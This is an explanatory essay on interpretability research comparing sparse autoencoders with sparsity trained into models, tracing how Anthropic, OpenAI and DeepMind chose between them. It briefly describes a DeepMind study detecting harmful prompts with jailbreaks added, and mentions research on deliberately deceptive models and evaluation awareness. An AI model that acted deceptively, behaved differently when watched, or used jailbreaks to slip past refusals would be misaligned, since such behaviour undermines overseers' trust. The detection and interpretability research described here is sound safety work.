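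Training a model to resist adversarial attacks reduced superposition, as expected, but removing it completely required training against attacks 80% as large as the input. Elhage and colleagues dropped the idea because adversarial training was expensive and complicated, and they preferred to work on other approaches.

A year later, Bricken and colleagues gave different reasons. They had by then tried all three strategies and called the architectural one "fundamentally non-viable" because cross-entropy can reward polysemantic neurons even without superposition. For the second strategy, they found that the standard methods for finding feature directions, known as dictionary learning, had significant problems with overfitting. The SAE was a deliberately weaker version of these methods. It could also handle very large datasets, which they thought necessary for finding the features of a model trained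 on varied text.

Bricken and colleagues were willing to accept a large loss of performance because they thought a model without superposition would be the "cleanest" object for later analysis. Convenience was not among the reasons given.

Anthropic's researchers held the two routes to different standards, however. They rejected architectural changes because they did not believe such changes could produce *fully* monosemantic language models, but they recommended SAE latents as *more* monosemantic than neurons. No SAE has met the first standard, as the work on absorption shows. The top-k story model probably meets the second, since its neurons scored far higher for interpretability than those of the loss-matched dense model. The reason Anthropic gave in 2023 therefore doesn't justify preferring SAEs today, though its researchers could not have known about this result at the time.

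### How SAEs spread

Bricken and colleagues credit outside groups that had independently tried SAEs in response to *Toy Models*, work that led to a 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI fitted SAEs to GPT-4 in 2024, Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope collection, and open collections for Llama and Qwen followed. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls SAEs the hot topic of mechanistic interpretability over the previous year and a half, and adds that few studies had rigorously compared them with standard baselines.

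The work on Claude 3 Sonnet shows most clearly the practical appeal of fitting SAEs to a model that is already trained. Templeton and colleagues point out that they studied the exact model Anthropic was then offering to customers, including its later fine-tuning. After the one-layer study, a major worry had been that SAEs would not work on large models and so could not contribute to AI safety in practice. The team therefore made scaling them up a major priority. To study Claude using top-k layers instead, Anthropic would have had to train a second Claude with those layers and then show that the two models compute alike.

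Researchers who build sparsity into their models have described the other practical advantages of SAEs most plainly. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI say that a critical disadvantage of their weight-sparse method is that it requires training new models from scratch, and that these models are extremely inefficient to train and run. A researcher who fits an SAE must train the SAE but does not have to repeat the original training, and users of the model lose no performance.

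By July 2024, Anthropic's Chris Olah thought the field had made "very significant progress" on superposition. A year earlier he would have called it the most important problem in mechanistic interpretability, but he now turned to the hurdles that would come after it. In the same notes, he described a limit that SAEs might never overcome. Anthropic's SAEs had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the SAEs had found. He compared the rare features to dark matter because they may make up most of the features and yet be effectively impossible to observe.

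Building sparsity into the model would not obviously solve this problem. A top-k layer would have to either use a separate neuron for every coffee shop or represent some shops with combinations of neurons, as an ordinary model presumably does.

### Google DeepMind tests SAEs on a practical task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put much of its effort into SAEs, tested whether they helped with a task people already wanted to do. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, after adding jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals) to some of the harmful ones and making others harmless by asking the model only to count the words. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that had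 not appeared in training.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage on these new prompts because an ordinary linear probe can pick up on many accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. If SAE latents stand for real concepts such as danger or violence, a detector limited to a few of them should be less likely to rely on those differences.

On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new ones. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Detectors with about 20 latents did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. The public SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, and fine-tuning them on such data closed only about half the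 gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. On familiar test prompts, these scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on new prompts they scored 0.048 lower. Some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts was therefore in the reconstruction error, and testing only on familiar prompts would barely have revealed this.

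SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learnt to rely on them. The published results therefore slightly understate what SAEs contributed. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs could uncover such flaws about as well.

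It is unclear what the detection result implies about how well SAE latents describe the model. The linear probe learns from labelled examples of harmful intent, whereas the SAE is trained without labels. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case a perfect SAE would have no latent for it, but a probe could still combine many concepts into a useful direction. Smith and colleagues give this as one of several possible explanations; another is that the SAE failed to learn the right concepts. They say they are no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. If a top-k model also lacked a single concept of harmful intent, its neurons could do worse than a probe too, so the result is evidence that SAEs are less useful than hoped but little evidence for training top-k layers into the model instead.

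### Why DeepMind lowered its priority for SAEs

Smith and colleagues wrote that the detection result alone would not have changed their plans. Other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) also influenced them, as did the small number of clear successes. They reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. Not all of this evidence is independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda of the DeepMind team also co-authored the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

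Smith and colleagues also criticised one of the measures on which SAEs had scored well. Researchers usually average the automated interpretability score over randomly chosen latents, so a latent that fires constantly counts no more than one that almost never fires. If an SAE has 9,900 rare latents that score 0.9 and 100 common ones that score 0.5, the plain average is 0.896. But if 20 of the 30 latents active on a typical token are common ones, the average over those 30 is only 0.63. They recommend weighting latents by how often they fire. The same objection applies to the top-k story model, whose score comes from 100 randomly chosen neurons.

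The team therefore gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It judged SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, unlikely to transform the field any time soon, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still saw a use for them in exploring unexplained behaviour, and it encouraged others to work on specific faults in SAEs, citing Matryoshka SAEs as a promising example. Its own members moved on to work that didn't require a top-k model: comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

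By the end of 2025 the change had become a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where researchers can measure progress with proxy tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple activation steering had worked better than complex methods. On this view, the choice between trained-in neurons and SAE latents matters only if one of them gives better results on a useful task.

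### Two ways to get from units to circuits

Anthropic kept the dense model but changed what it fitted afterwards. For circuit tracing in 2025, Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders and kept its attention. Barez and colleagues describe the result as an attribution graph, which shows how the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the output. Transcoders suit this purpose better than SAEs because they approximate what a layer computes, which lets a researcher follow a computation through the model.

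Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt, mainly to avoid interference weights. These are connections between features that exist only because the features' directions overlap, like the ε entries in the toy model. Someone who read all the weights between latents would find many interference weights mixed in with the useful ones. On a single prompt most latents are inactive, and connections from them contribute nothing, so much of the interference disappears. However, the graph explains only that prompt rather than the model as a whole. Olah and his co-authors regard interference weights as a central obstacle to going further.

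OpenAI reacted to similar difficulties by returning to specially trained models. Leo Gao led both its 2024 SAE study and its 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers, so unfamiliarity with SAEs doesn't explain the change of direction. Gao and colleagues argue that circuits built from latents are readable because they hide complicated computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model. They note that one earlier method needed thousands of SAE latents and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. They also note that Anthropic's graphs leave some attention patterns unexplained and have noisy weights outside a single prompt.

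This approach returned to building sparsity into the model, but mainly by limiting connections rather than using top-k layers. Barez and colleagues see a reason for this in earlier SoLU models, which recovered hidden features through the next normalisation step. They take this as a sign that constraining one layer may just move superposition elsewhere, which makes constraints on the whole network more attractive.

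### The return of top-k layers

The researchers who trained top-k language models in 2025 and 2026 had reasons closer to Anthropic's original ones. Takahashi and his co-authors wanted units that stay the same from one training checkpoint to the next. They also wanted to avoid an ambiguity in SAEs, where a concept can be missing either because the model lacks it or because the SAE failed to find it. Units trained into the model also have no reconstruction error.

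A researcher who finds no neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge in a top-k model cannot conclude that the model lacks the concept. There is no SAE that could have missed it, but the model might still represent the bridge with a combination of neurons or in one of its dense parts.

Disappointment with SAEs seems to have been another motive. Korznikov and colleagues introduced their tests of partly random SAEs by citing a growing number of negative results, and three of the six authors then helped build the top-k story model. The first project may have led to the second, judging by the order of publication and the shared authors.

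Barez and colleagues argue more generally for building interpretability into the model, because the analysis can then preserve more of the original computation than an approximation fitted afterwards. This argument holds only when the researcher wants to understand the redesigned model itself.

### Which route dominates now

Most published work is still on methods fitted afterwards. In the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, SAEs, transcoders and their relatives take up about 15 pages, while five kinds of interpretability by design take up about three in total. The part on sparse activations is less than a page long and describes only SoLU, so it omits the top-k language models of 2025 and 2026. Page counts are a crude measure, because there is more to report about a method that more people have used.

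Researchers have fitted SAEs to GPT-4 and to a production version of Claude, while the largest models trained with top-k layers in interpretability studies have about a billion parameters.

SAEs are less central to the laboratories' work than they were in 2024. Judging by what the three laboratories published in 2025, Anthropic was tracing circuits with transcoders, OpenAI was training weight-sparse models, and DeepMind preferred whatever method did best on a practical task, often a linear probe. None of the three had made top-k layers its main approach.

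Researchers who still recommend SAEs increasingly recommend them for discovery. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good for finding unknown ones. Barez and colleagues similarly prefer supervised methods when someone can supply labelled examples of a concept, and SAEs for open-ended exploration. This distinction fits DeepMind's experience, in which other methods beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent but SAEs revealed the question marks.

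### How much the preference proves

The popularity of SAEs is weak evidence that their latents are closer to a model's real units than trained-in neurons are, because the laboratories committed to SAEs before anyone had compared the two methods fairly. The researchers who preferred SAEs did not claim to have settled the question. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description, though they thought that finding similar features in different models favoured the first view. Templeton and colleagues, who were then scaling up SAEs as a major priority, admitted that they had no rigorous way to test whether their latents faithfully captured the model's computation.

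Even without such evidence, access explains much of the preference for SAEs. A laboratory examining its own product has to start from the dense model it has already trained. An academic group can download finished SAEs for Gemma or Llama, but has far fewer top-k language models to choose from and would usually have to train its own. As more people use SAEs, more tools and published baselines become available, which makes SAEs even easier for the next group to choose.

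OpenAI's choice is slightly more informative than a convenient one would be, because its method needs far more compute. The choice suggests that the researchers seriously doubted whether units fitted afterwards would ever give a complete explanation. But their goal differs from that of someone who wants to monitor a deployed model. They hope to train a series of understandable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and to use the circuits they find to decide what to look for in larger dense models. Those circuits are a useful guide only if sparse and dense models learn the same kinds of circuits. Gao and colleagues call that plausible but describe their evidence for it as preliminary.
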